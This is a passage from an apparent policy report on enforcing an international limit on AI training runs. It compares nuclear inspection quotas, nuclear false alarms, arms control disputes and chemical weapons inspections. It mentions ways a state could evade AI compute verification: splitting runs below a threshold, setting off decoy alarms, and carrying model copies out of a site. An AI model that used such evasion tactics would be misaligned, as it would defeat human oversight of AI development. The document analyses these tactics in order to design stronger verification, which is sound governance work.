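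A government can also try a less harmful check, such as a freeze or an inspection, before using force. An enormous M lowers the threshold for these checks as well, so a government with these beliefs should demand one on very slight suspicion. If the freeze holds, waiting does not weaken the option of a strike. If the run continues during the check, however, delay can do great harm. At a 27% probability of violation and an M of a million, a fall in e from 0.8 to 0.7 adds 27,000 units of expected loss, far more than the 60 units at stake for an innocent party.

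Fear of extinction is a good argument for frequent inspections and quick, reversible halts. It supports a strike on weak evidence only if the strike is unlikely to start a catastrophic war or wreck the treaty, and a government would need to defend each assumption separately.

### Three inspections or seven?

Checks can be risky for the party that has to accept them. In the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the inspectors would be spies. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, quote his later admission that inspectors would have discovered Soviet weakness.

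The original American demand followed a rule of one inspection for every five unidentified events. In a letter explaining the rule (*Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*), Dean (1963) recalls that Soviet scientists claimed no more than 60 such events a year in their country, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and the United States set a maximum of 20 inspections for 100 events.

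By late 1962, US officials considered eight to ten on-site inspections a year enough to deter cheating on a nuclear test ban. In February 1963 they reduced their demand to seven, while the Soviet side stayed at two or three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. President Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five.

The table shows what inspectors could achieve with these numbers if 100 unidentified events occurred in a year and they picked among the events at random. In practice they would choose the most suspicious events and do better.

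| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of five secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 68% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |

Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but the table doesn't show that seven would be enough. That depends on how much a potential cheater fears exposure and how much harm a few secret tests would do. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that the United States, by asking for only seven, had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few. An article in War on the Rocks argues that both seven and three were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

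Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, argued that a small quota of inspections would not work in practice. The United States would never want to be left with none for the rest of the year, so it would hold some back. After it used one, the two sides would argue about whether it could use the others. A quota of two or three would thus amount to one usable inspection. Dean and Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, also disagreed about whether Dean had once offered to accept three. Dean firmly denied that he had.

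Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted that the American position on inspections carried some risk, but thought the United States would face a greater risk without a treaty. His view did not prevail, and the treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal.

An AI agreement could run into the same dispute. As the War on the Rocks article points out, records that prove a training run stayed below the limit could also reveal how quickly a country can bring its chips into use, or which sites support its military. A government that fears this will believe every inspection does substantial harm to an innocent party, and will want stronger evidence before allowing one. The article proposes monitoring that proves compliance without revealing other secrets, but concedes that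 nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

### Criteria for AI incidents

Written criteria can also fail if they rule out acting on weak evidence until it is too late. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. The cases were accidents, attacks and other harms, not breaches of a training limit, but some of the problems would also arise under a treaty.

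Assessors apply the criteria in order. They first ask whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether it is within scope. They then check for a few dangers that call for immediate escalation, such as AI help with a chemical weapon or the theft of a model's weights. Later steps cover links to earlier incidents, severity, spread across borders, permanent harm and near misses. Depending on the answers, assessors escalate the case, send an alert or discard the case.

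Five of the ten cases led to escalation, including a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign. Two led to alerts and three to no international action. One of those three, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, failed the framework's first step because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. A strict requirement for proof at that step can remove a dangerous case before anyone considers how bad it might be.

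Gomez and colleagues also found that existing laws tend to apply only after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues recommend acting earlier when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single organisation can see both the danger and its consequences. The World Health Organization already has such a rule for smallpox, which requires countries to report even a single case.

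Their framework leaves out intent because investigators can rarely determine it early. A treaty body could also leave intent out when deciding on a freeze, since a freeze does not require a finding of guilt. It could then consider who ordered the run when it decides on sanctions.

The exercise is a limited test of evidence standards because the same team wrote and applied the criteria, other assessors might have classified some cases differently, and ten cases are too few to estimate how often the criteria would produce false alarms. The finding about cumulative harm is still useful because it follows from the text of the rules. California's law refers to "a single incident" and doesn't provide for adding related incidents together. A treaty with the same gap would be easy to evade. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, three linked runs of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would each be allowed, although together they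 would exceed the limit by 50%.

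## What do nuclear warning systems teach about acting within minutes?

Nuclear planners have decades of experience with uncertain alarms and very short deadlines. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. It has been part of US strategy since the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The warning system has had several false alarms, none of which led to a launch.

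### From launch to decision

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. The table counts minutes from the start of the attack and follows a timeline by Global Zero (2020), which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons.

| Minute | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust while the rocket motors burn |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
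| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and advisers join a call |
| 9 to 10 | The commander of US nuclear forces briefs the president on the threat and the options |

The president can't spend all of the remaining 20 minutes deciding, because officers have to pass on the order, crews have to carry it out, and the missiles have to get clear of their silos. A 1975 study by the research institute RAND allowed about seven minutes between the president's decision and the missiles reaching high altitude. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, estimates that a president would have two to three minutes at best to weigh the options. Missiles from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time.

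*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains how two kinds of sensors confirm an attack. Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' motors, and ground radars then track the missiles. In 1980 four command posts compared the data by telephone. They included NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assessed attacks, and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Duty officers held the first conference. If they saw a possible threat, senior commanders joined a second. The president would have joined a third, which nobody had ever called.

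### Why plan to launch so early?

American planners feared that a Soviet strike would destroy their Minuteman missiles in the ground. Launching the missiles on warning would let the United States use them to retaliate, though it would not stop the incoming warheads. Harold Brown, later defense secretary, argued in 1970 that the prospect of such a launch would make a Soviet attack riskier and less attractive. The Reagan administration directed that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but should keep Soviet planners uncertain about it.

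People have objected to launch on warning for as long as the posture has existed. A study for President Eisenhower's National Security Council pointed out that commanders can recall bombers but not missiles. According to one witness, Robert McNamara told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. In 1969 a White House analyst found that half the initial reports from one type of warning radar were false. William Odom, a military aide in the Carter White House, also objected that American missiles launched on warning would hit silos that were already empty.

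George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama, as president, both questioned the posture, but neither changed it. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) describes how the posture's defenders now justify it mainly as a deterrent. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that presidents "decide under attack" instead, because cyberattacks and over-reliance on automated systems make a rushed decision less trustworthy. That would work only if enough leaders and weapons survived to carry out the decision.

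### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Software for testing the computers had put a simulated attack on the live display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Defense Secretary Brown's explanation to President Carter. Officers noticed inconsistencies within about a minute, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. They judged the warning false in under six minutes.

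Ten fighters still took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes a second-hand account of how Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

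On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, officers doubted the warning because data coming directly from the sensors showed no attack and the numbers on different screens did not match. The false warning came from test messages that NORAD constantly sent its command posts. These messages gave the number of missiles as zero, but a faulty 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

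Ending the alert took longer, and the whole episode lasted about 33 minutes, according to declassified military records. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The fault recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted about 17 minutes. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* reported at the time that each alert had lasted only three minutes.

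The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 depended much more on one officer's judgement. Satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the warning bunker, decided that the report was false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. Radars could not have picked up any missiles until some minutes later, when they showed nothing unusual and confirmed his judgement. RFE/RL reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missiles, and that software had failed to filter it out.

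Petrov's doubts had some technical basis. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judges that the system can detect a massive attack but is unreliable for individual launches. The political situation gave Petrov no reason to doubt the alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, recount that tensions were high and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

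On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar crew detected a rocket off northern Norway with a flight path like that of an American Trident II submarine missile. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch a month earlier, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), but the notice had not reached the crew. The Russians kept tracking the rocket until they could see that it was not heading for Russia. Calmer relations with the West probably also helped prevent escalation.

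Accounts of the 1995 alarm differ widely. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) gives estimates of its length ranging from minutes to half an hour. Some writers describe President Yeltsin with his nuclear briefcase open, minutes from deciding whether to retaliate. Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day, and that officials may have staged the briefcase scene the next day. He also says that Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching. But the National Security Archive considers President Putin's 2018 statements strong evidence that Russia would launch on warning.

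### Does the lack of a launch prove that the system is safe?

Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm was reassuring overall, because people had overruled a computer error. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the alarms of June 1980 had not brought the country close to war. They had good reasons, since the sensors worked and several more people would have had to make mistakes before anyone fired a missile.

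The peaceful outcomes are much weaker evidence that the system was safe. Historians can study these alarms only because none started a nuclear war, so the record would look the same whether the system was safe or lucky. Four alarms are also a tiny sample. Even if each had carried a 20% chance of a mistaken launch, there would have been a 41% chance that all four ended safely.

A more useful question is what stopped each alarm and whether that safeguard might have failed. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that commanders might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Such a coincidence was realistic. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, senior commanders held a conference about four real Soviet missiles, which a submarine crew had launched for training. If the false numbers had appeared that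 day, the sensors would have been detecting real missiles too.

Official reassurance also deserves some caution. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces went on higher alert in 1979, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the warning appeared, that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes.

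Frequent alarms can also make people worse at recognising a real attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater counted 147 events in 18 months that might have threatened North America, or about eight a month. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about false alerts. The senators wondered whether officers could cope with a real attack that began with a burst of false data. A country planning to break an AI treaty might likewise set off a few harmless alarms first, so that inspectors would take the real one less seriously.

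### What makes a false alarm less dangerous?

Using two kinds of sensors helps because they make different mistakes. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor in infrared satellite data, but it does not produce a moving object on radar. An analysis published by the Nautilus Institute describes how US Strategic Command still uses both kinds to judge a threat. But a second kind of sensor would not have prevented the false alarm of June 1980, because the fault was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's conclusions. Officers caught the error because some of them could also see the original sensor data.

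Afterwards, NORAD stopped using the format of an attack warning for its test messages and installed a display of its outgoing messages, which it previously could not see. Under most conditions, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

A more fundamental remedy is to have forces that can survive a first strike. Submarines hidden at sea can retaliate hours or days later, so a president who has them loses much less by waiting. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, also suggests deciding in advance what leaders would need to know after an attack, so they could assess the damage faster.

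Many critics want to "de-alert" missiles so that nobody can launch them within minutes. This makes a mistaken launch harder, but Podvig (2006) argues in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that a partial reduction, leaving about 500 warheads on high alert on each side, would not reduce the risk, because Russia's forces would be nearly as vulnerable to a first strike as before. Putting missiles back on alert during a crisis could also frighten the other side.

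Hotlines and launch notifications let a government explain an event before its rival misreads it. They work only if the message quickly reaches the person watching the screen, which did not happen in 1995. The diplomatic exchange over the 1979 alarm was even less useful. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who had probably read about the alarm in the press, complained to Carter five days after it. The United States took another 20 days to reply that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". A US defence official could not promise that Soviet officers would never respond to American precautions with an alert of their own.

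### How much of this applies to AI?

Time is the most obvious difference. The table compares a missile's flight with some of the training runs discussed earlier.

| Training run | Duration | Multiple of a 30-minute missile flight |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP on 100,000 H100s | about 7 hours | 14 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s | about 2.9 days | 140 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s | about 146 days | 7,000 |

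These multiples overstate the advantage, because satellites detect a missile almost immediately after launch, while a secret training run might go unnoticed until its last days. Detecting a run early therefore matters more than having a plan to strike within minutes.

If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, it would take about eight years before the 146-day run could be done in half an hour on the same chips, which leaves time to adapt. A sudden discovery might leave no time, because it could make a half-finished run or an existing model dangerous with little further training. Governments might then have only days or hours to act, without any signal as clear as a rocket's exhaust.

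Evidence about a suspected treaty violation would usually be weaker too. Working radars can hardly miss a mass missile attack, so if they detect nothing, the alarm is almost certainly false. Remote sensors can seldom show whether a suspected data centre is breaking the treaty, because a busy site may be doing permitted work. Inspectors would have to examine the computation itself to get evidence nearly as conclusive as radar's.

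Petrov could also compare the alarm with a fairly clear idea of a real attack. AI analysts have no example of a secret run that broke a treaty, so it would be risky to dismiss a site because it looked too small or too slow. A small signal can be ambiguous even to nuclear officers. In 1995, for example, some Russian planners worried that a single missile exploding at high altitude might blind their radars before a larger attack.

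On the other hand, a mistaken response to an AI alarm can do far less harm than a nuclear launch. A temporary freeze is like starting the bombers' engines, which got them ready to fly without committing anyone to an attack. Sabotage and air strikes are more like launching missiles, because nobody can undo the damage.

A harder problem is that a state has no obvious AI equivalent of missile submarines. Submarines let a president retaliate after an attack, and launching sooner would not save the cities under attack. But responding quickly to a training run might prevent the harm altogether. If a state waited and its rival completed a superintelligence, retaliation might be useless or impossible.

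Whether anything could fill this gap depends on what the state fears. If it mainly fears falling behind, it might get some of the same security from a paused AI programme that it could quickly restart, or from nuclear forces that the rival's AI could not disable. Neither would help much against a superintelligence that nobody controlled, so governments that fear extinction would still feel pressure to act early.

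The nuclear rule against taking irreversible action on a single warning should still apply to AI, but to follow it safely, states would have to find suspected runs early and halt them while they check. The people who decide should see the original evidence from each source as well as the combined assessment, since seeing the original evidence exposed the error in June 1980. If a country gives notice of a large permitted run, the treaty body should make sure the notice reaches the analysts watching the site. Hart and Goldwater also recommended separating the job of deciding whether an attack is real from the job of responding to it. An AI treaty could do the same, so that the officials who judge the evidence are not also preparing the strike.

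## How long did past arms control disputes take to resolve?

Governments that suspect a breach of an arms control treaty have usually taken years to end the dispute. By contrast, American officers needed minutes to reject a false missile warning in November 1979, because working sensors showed no launches. The table gives the dates for four well-known treaty disputes.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a Soviet station that broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The 9M729 is a Russian cruise missile that the United States says broke the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. North Korea and Iran had each agreed to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

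| Case | First detection | Public charge | Formal finding | Remedy in effect | Detection to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | July 1983 in the press, 1984 officially | 1984, by the United States | May 1990, dismantling begins | 6 years 10 months |
| 9M729 missile | By 2011 | July 2014 | July 2014, by the United States | None; US withdrawal in 2019 | About 8 years to withdrawal |
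| North Korea | By December 1992 | February 1993 | 1 April 1993, by the IAEA | 21 October 1994, Agreed Framework | About 22 months |
| Iran | August 2002 | August 2002, by an opposition group | 24 September 2005, by the IAEA | 23 December 2006, first UN sanctions | 4 years 4 months |

Only the Soviet Union fully corrected its violation. North Korea promised to return to compliance, Iran continued its violation after being penalized, and Russia kept its missile.

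### Krasnoyarsk: a known violation that lasted years

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that they could not guide interceptors over the interior. In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, thousands of miles from the border it faced. Builders had been working on it for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, and it was due to start operating in 1987.

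The main fact was easy to establish, since the radar's location alone broke the treaty. According to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019), the United States raised the matter that year in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two countries discussed treaty questions. It published its finding in 1984. Soviet officials replied that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and suggested a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk.

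American analysts concluded in a leaked classified report that the radar could not track space launches, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Soviet officials privately knew that the Americans were right. In a note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not publicly admit the violation until 23 October 1989, almost three years later.

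Soviet negotiators spent part of that time seeking something in return. They first wanted the United States to dismantle radars in Greenland and England. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that they later offered to remove their own radar if the Americans would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. Pride mattered too. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought that the Americans were determined to make the Russians lose face and that the Russians were just as determined to avoid it.

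The American government had its own reasons to let the dispute continue. President Reagan had recently announced a plan for a national missile defence, which the ABM Treaty did not permit. Podvig and Woolf note that a Soviet violation helped him answer his critics. In 1988, five years after the satellite found the radar, a Pentagon-led study of possible responses was still unfinished. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* thought it highly unlikely that the government would risk a collapse of arms control just before the November election.

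The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, eventually gave way because he wanted a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, and the radar was blocking it. In September 1989 Shevardnadze told the US secretary of state that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reports that workers began taking the radar down only in May 1990.

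The dispute lasted nearly seven years but did little military harm, because the radar never went into service. The Soviet Union said at the time that it had stopped construction in October 1987, although a later newspaper report gives October 1988. A half-built radar is useless and cannot be moved, which may not be true of a half-trained AI model.

### The 9M729: two tests that each looked legal

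The facts about the Russian missile were much harder to establish. The INF Treaty let a country test a missile to the forbidden ranges from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 a long distance from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) explains that each test looked legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile, land-based missile that could fly a forbidden distance. Analysts therefore had to show that both tests involved the same missile.

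Russia first launched the 9M729 missile in 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014), or in 2008, according to CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)*. American intelligence officials were concerned about it by 2011, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defences. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty.

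Even then, the US government left out much of the evidence. No US official publicly named the missile until November 2017, and the director of national intelligence explained the two kinds of test a year later, according to DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system*. The government was probably protecting its sources, since details of a test can reveal how a foreign agency observed it. But outsiders could not easily check the charge without knowing which missile it concerned.

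The State Department reported every year from 2014 to 2018 that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with a banned missile. Russia finished testing the missile in 2015 and had armed several battalions with it by the end of 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. The United States had little to gain from leaving the treaty quickly, because withdrawal would free Russia to deploy such missiles openly. When the United States withdrew in 2019, it regained the right to build similar weapons, but Russia kept the ones it had.

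### Learning the facts and deciding what to do

North Korea's case moved fastest. In December 1992 the IAEA asked to visit two nuclear waste sites that might show the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared, according to the History News Network. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

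The board reached this finding 35 days after its resolution of 25 February calling for the inspection. It could act that quickly because North Korea's refusal of the inspection was sufficient grounds, so the board did not have to prove that the country had hidden plutonium. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule, so that a government that blocked inspectors could not delay a finding for months by arguing about what its chips were doing.

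Deciding on a response took much longer. The UN Security Council called on North Korea to comply on 11 May but imposed no penalty. North Korea warned that it would treat sanctions as an act of war. In February 1994 it accepted inspections at seven sites, less than a week before a deadline that could have led to sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Agrees to Inspection of 7 Nuclear Sites*. The deadline secured the inspections agreement, but the wider dispute continued until the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October.

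In Iran's case, an opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and satellite images confirmed them that December, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Milestones*. By June 2003 the IAEA had reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The United States accused Iran of non-compliance in September 2003, as RFE/RL reports, while Britain, France and Germany negotiated a suspension of Iran's most sensitive nuclear work.

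*Iran's Nuclear Program* (Squassoni, 2006) dates the collapse of those talks to August 2005. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance the next month and reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council voted for sanctions on 23 December, 15 months after the finding. Any of the five permanent members could have vetoed the sanctions, so they had to be acceptable to all five. They did not stop the programme, and by February 2007 Iran had expanded its uranium enrichment, according to a KTVZ timeline.

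The next table divides each dispute into three stages. The fact-finding stage ends with the discovery of the radar's location in the radar dispute, the American accusation in the missile dispute, the IAEA's finding in the North Korean dispute, and the IAEA's June 2003 report in the Iranian dispute. These dividing lines are judgements, since governments kept learning while they negotiated.

| Case | Violation undetected | Learning the main facts | Deciding and acting |
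|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 4 years | Weeks at most | Nearly 7 years |
| 9M729 missile | 3 to 4 years after the first launch | About 3 years | About 5 years |
| North Korea | Unclear | About 4 months | About 19 months |
| Iran | Up to two decades | About 10 months | About 42 months |

In all four cases, deciding and acting took longer than learning the main facts. Better sensors would have helped most with the missile, but would have saved almost no time in the argument over the radar. They might also have revealed the violations earlier.

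### How quickly can treaty procedures work?

A treaty can set much shorter deadlines. A permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), monitors compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under *Article IX* of the convention, a member with doubts about another can ask it for an explanation, which is due within 10 days. The member can also request a challenge inspection, which is an on-site inspection of a suspected location, without asking for an explanation first.

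The table lists the main deadlines for a challenge inspection. The later deadlines come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| OPCW's Executive Council may cancel the inspection | Within 12 hours of the request |
| Notice to the accused before inspectors arrive in the country | At least 12 hours |
| Inspectors get inside the site | Within 108 hours of arriving in the country |
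| The inspection itself | No more than 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| Preliminary report | Within 72 hours of the inspectors' return |
| Final report | Within 30 days of the end of the inspection |

With the minimum notice, the steps up to the preliminary report take at most 11.5 days, plus travel. The voting rule also saves time, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote against it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The Security Council, by contrast, can act only if its members approve a measure.

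Yet by 2021, more than two decades after the convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection, and none seems to have done so since. The OPCW still has to keep inspectors ready for one, and it reports regularly on their readiness, as in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022).

Governments with strong suspicions have chosen methods other than challenge inspections. A US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and raised allegations about Sudan. It asked the OPCW to identify those responsible in Ukraine and called on Sudan to complete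 its own investigation, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

The convention's text suggests some reasons for this reluctance. The accuser must provide the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a source. If the council decides the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost. An inspection that finds nothing would also help a guilty government defend itself. An AI treaty might avoid some of these problems by making short-notice inspections routine, so that nobody has to make an accusation to start one.

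Two other provisions would work badly in an AI treaty. The host may log off its computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but inspectors looking for a training run would need to know what the computers were doing. Inspectors also may not search people leaving the site or their private cars. That makes sense when inspectors are looking for a chemical plant, but someone could carry out a copy of an AI model on a storage drive.

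### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought negotiators paid too much attention to detecting violations. In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", he argued that a government will still cheat if it expects to prevent, avoid or withstand the reaction. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sets out and assesses the argument forty years later.

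Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. He also thought the injured country might let a violation pass to protect policies it cared about more. Military responses could be "restorative", meaning the injured country does what it would have done without the treaty, or they could go further and punish the violator. Restoration alone is a weak deterrent, because a cheater who escapes detection gains and one who gets caught is no worse off than before the treaty.

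A short calculation shows why the reaction matters so much. Let G be the gain from a successful violation, d the probability of detection, and r the probability that the injured country then responds in time. A timely response removes the gain and adds a penalty P. The violator's expected gain is

(1 − dr)G − drP,

so cheating is unattractive only if

P > G(1 − dr) ÷ (dr).

If detection is 90% likely and a response is certain to follow, a penalty of one-ninth of the gain from a violation is enough to deter it. If only 20% of detections lead to a response, the penalty must be about 4.6 times the gain. Perfect detection would reduce that only to 4 times, while doubling the chance of a response would reduce it to about 1.8 times. A government that expects to complete a superintelligence before anyone reacts can treat the chance of a response as close to zero, so almost no threatened penalty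 would deter it.

Roberts found that governments had gained many tools since 1961, including standing commissions, international inspectors and the Security Council. He reported that the US negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important part in changing North Korea's decisions. But Roberts also found that countries rarely help enforce a treaty when the violation does not threaten them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea, and East Asian states in Iraq. Many allies also distrusted American evidence after earlier disputed claims, two years before the false claims about Iraqi weapons.

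The missile dispute fits Iklé's pessimism well. The American withdrawal was a restorative measure that left Russia no worse off than it would have been without the treaty. The radar is a partial counterexample, because the United States got it removed without a punishment, by withholding a new treaty that Gorbachev wanted. Such pressure works only on a government that wants something from its accuser more than it wants the violation, and in this case the admission took six years.

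### Were governments slow because they could afford to be?

Perhaps none of these disputes shows how governments would behave in an emergency. Podvig and Woolf judge the Krasnoyarsk radar unsuitable for guiding interceptors. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists argued that even if all the charges against the Soviet Union were true, they would matter little strategically while the United States had 5,000 warheads on submarines. American officials could tolerate years of talks because the violation barely affected their security. In Syria, by contrast, the coalition acted within a week.

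This objection is persuasive for Krasnoyarsk but weaker for North Korea and Iran. The North Korean dispute took 22 months even though war seemed possible in the spring of 1994. Governments were worried about an Iranian bomb but were still slow to agree on sanctions. Urgency may make governments work harder, but it does not remove a veto or make retaliation less dangerous. The coalition moved quickly in Syria partly because it did not wait for an inspection.

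The accused states also had less freedom during these disputes than the long intervals suggest. Iran suspended some sensitive work during the European talks. North Korea let the IAEA continue limited monitoring in 1993 and 1994.

None of these procedures would have been fast enough to stop an AI violation that analysts first detected three days before it was complete. Even inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention might still be waiting to enter the site by then, since the host country can keep them out for four and a half days after they arrive.

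Thirty days would be enough for a challenge inspection. If the accused cooperated and the inspectors travelled quickly, the preliminary report would arrive with about 18 days left to choose a response and make it work. Requesting an explanation first could use up most of those days. The IAEA's quickest step in the North Korean case, from the board's resolution to its finding, took 35 days, five more than the deadline would allow.

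Within 150 days, the IAEA could have made its finding against North Korea, but no remedy would have followed. In Iran, satellite images would have confirmed the secret sites, but the head of the IAEA would not yet have visited the country. The Soviet Union would still have been denying that its radar broke the treaty. The United States would still have been more than two years from making any public charge about the Russian missile.

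These comparisons probably make arms control look slower than it usually is, because historians write about the disputes that went badly and seldom about questions that technical experts settled in a few meetings. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, for example, draws lessons from four notorious cases: German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea.

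The US-Soviet and US-Russian commissions dealt with many such questions. Podvig and Woolf report that most were fairly technical, and that an explanation or a change in procedure could resolve them. The commissions also helped with some serious matters, such as a dispute over a new Russian missile with several warheads, which the two countries settled in the 2000s under START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons. There seems to be no published average for how long these cases took, so we can't tell how unusual the four long disputes were.

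A similar commission could probably settle many honest disagreements about what an AI treaty covers. Podvig and Woolf find that the process works best when both governments want to avoid a political dispute. An innocent government usually wants to avoid one, but a government hiding a training run can use the meetings to gain time.

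## What have sabotage and force achieved, and at what cost?

Several governments have attacked suspected weapons programmes without waiting for UN Security Council authorisation. The table compares five cases. Some of the delays and motives are still disputed.

| Case | Evidence held | Time to act | Delay to the programme | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
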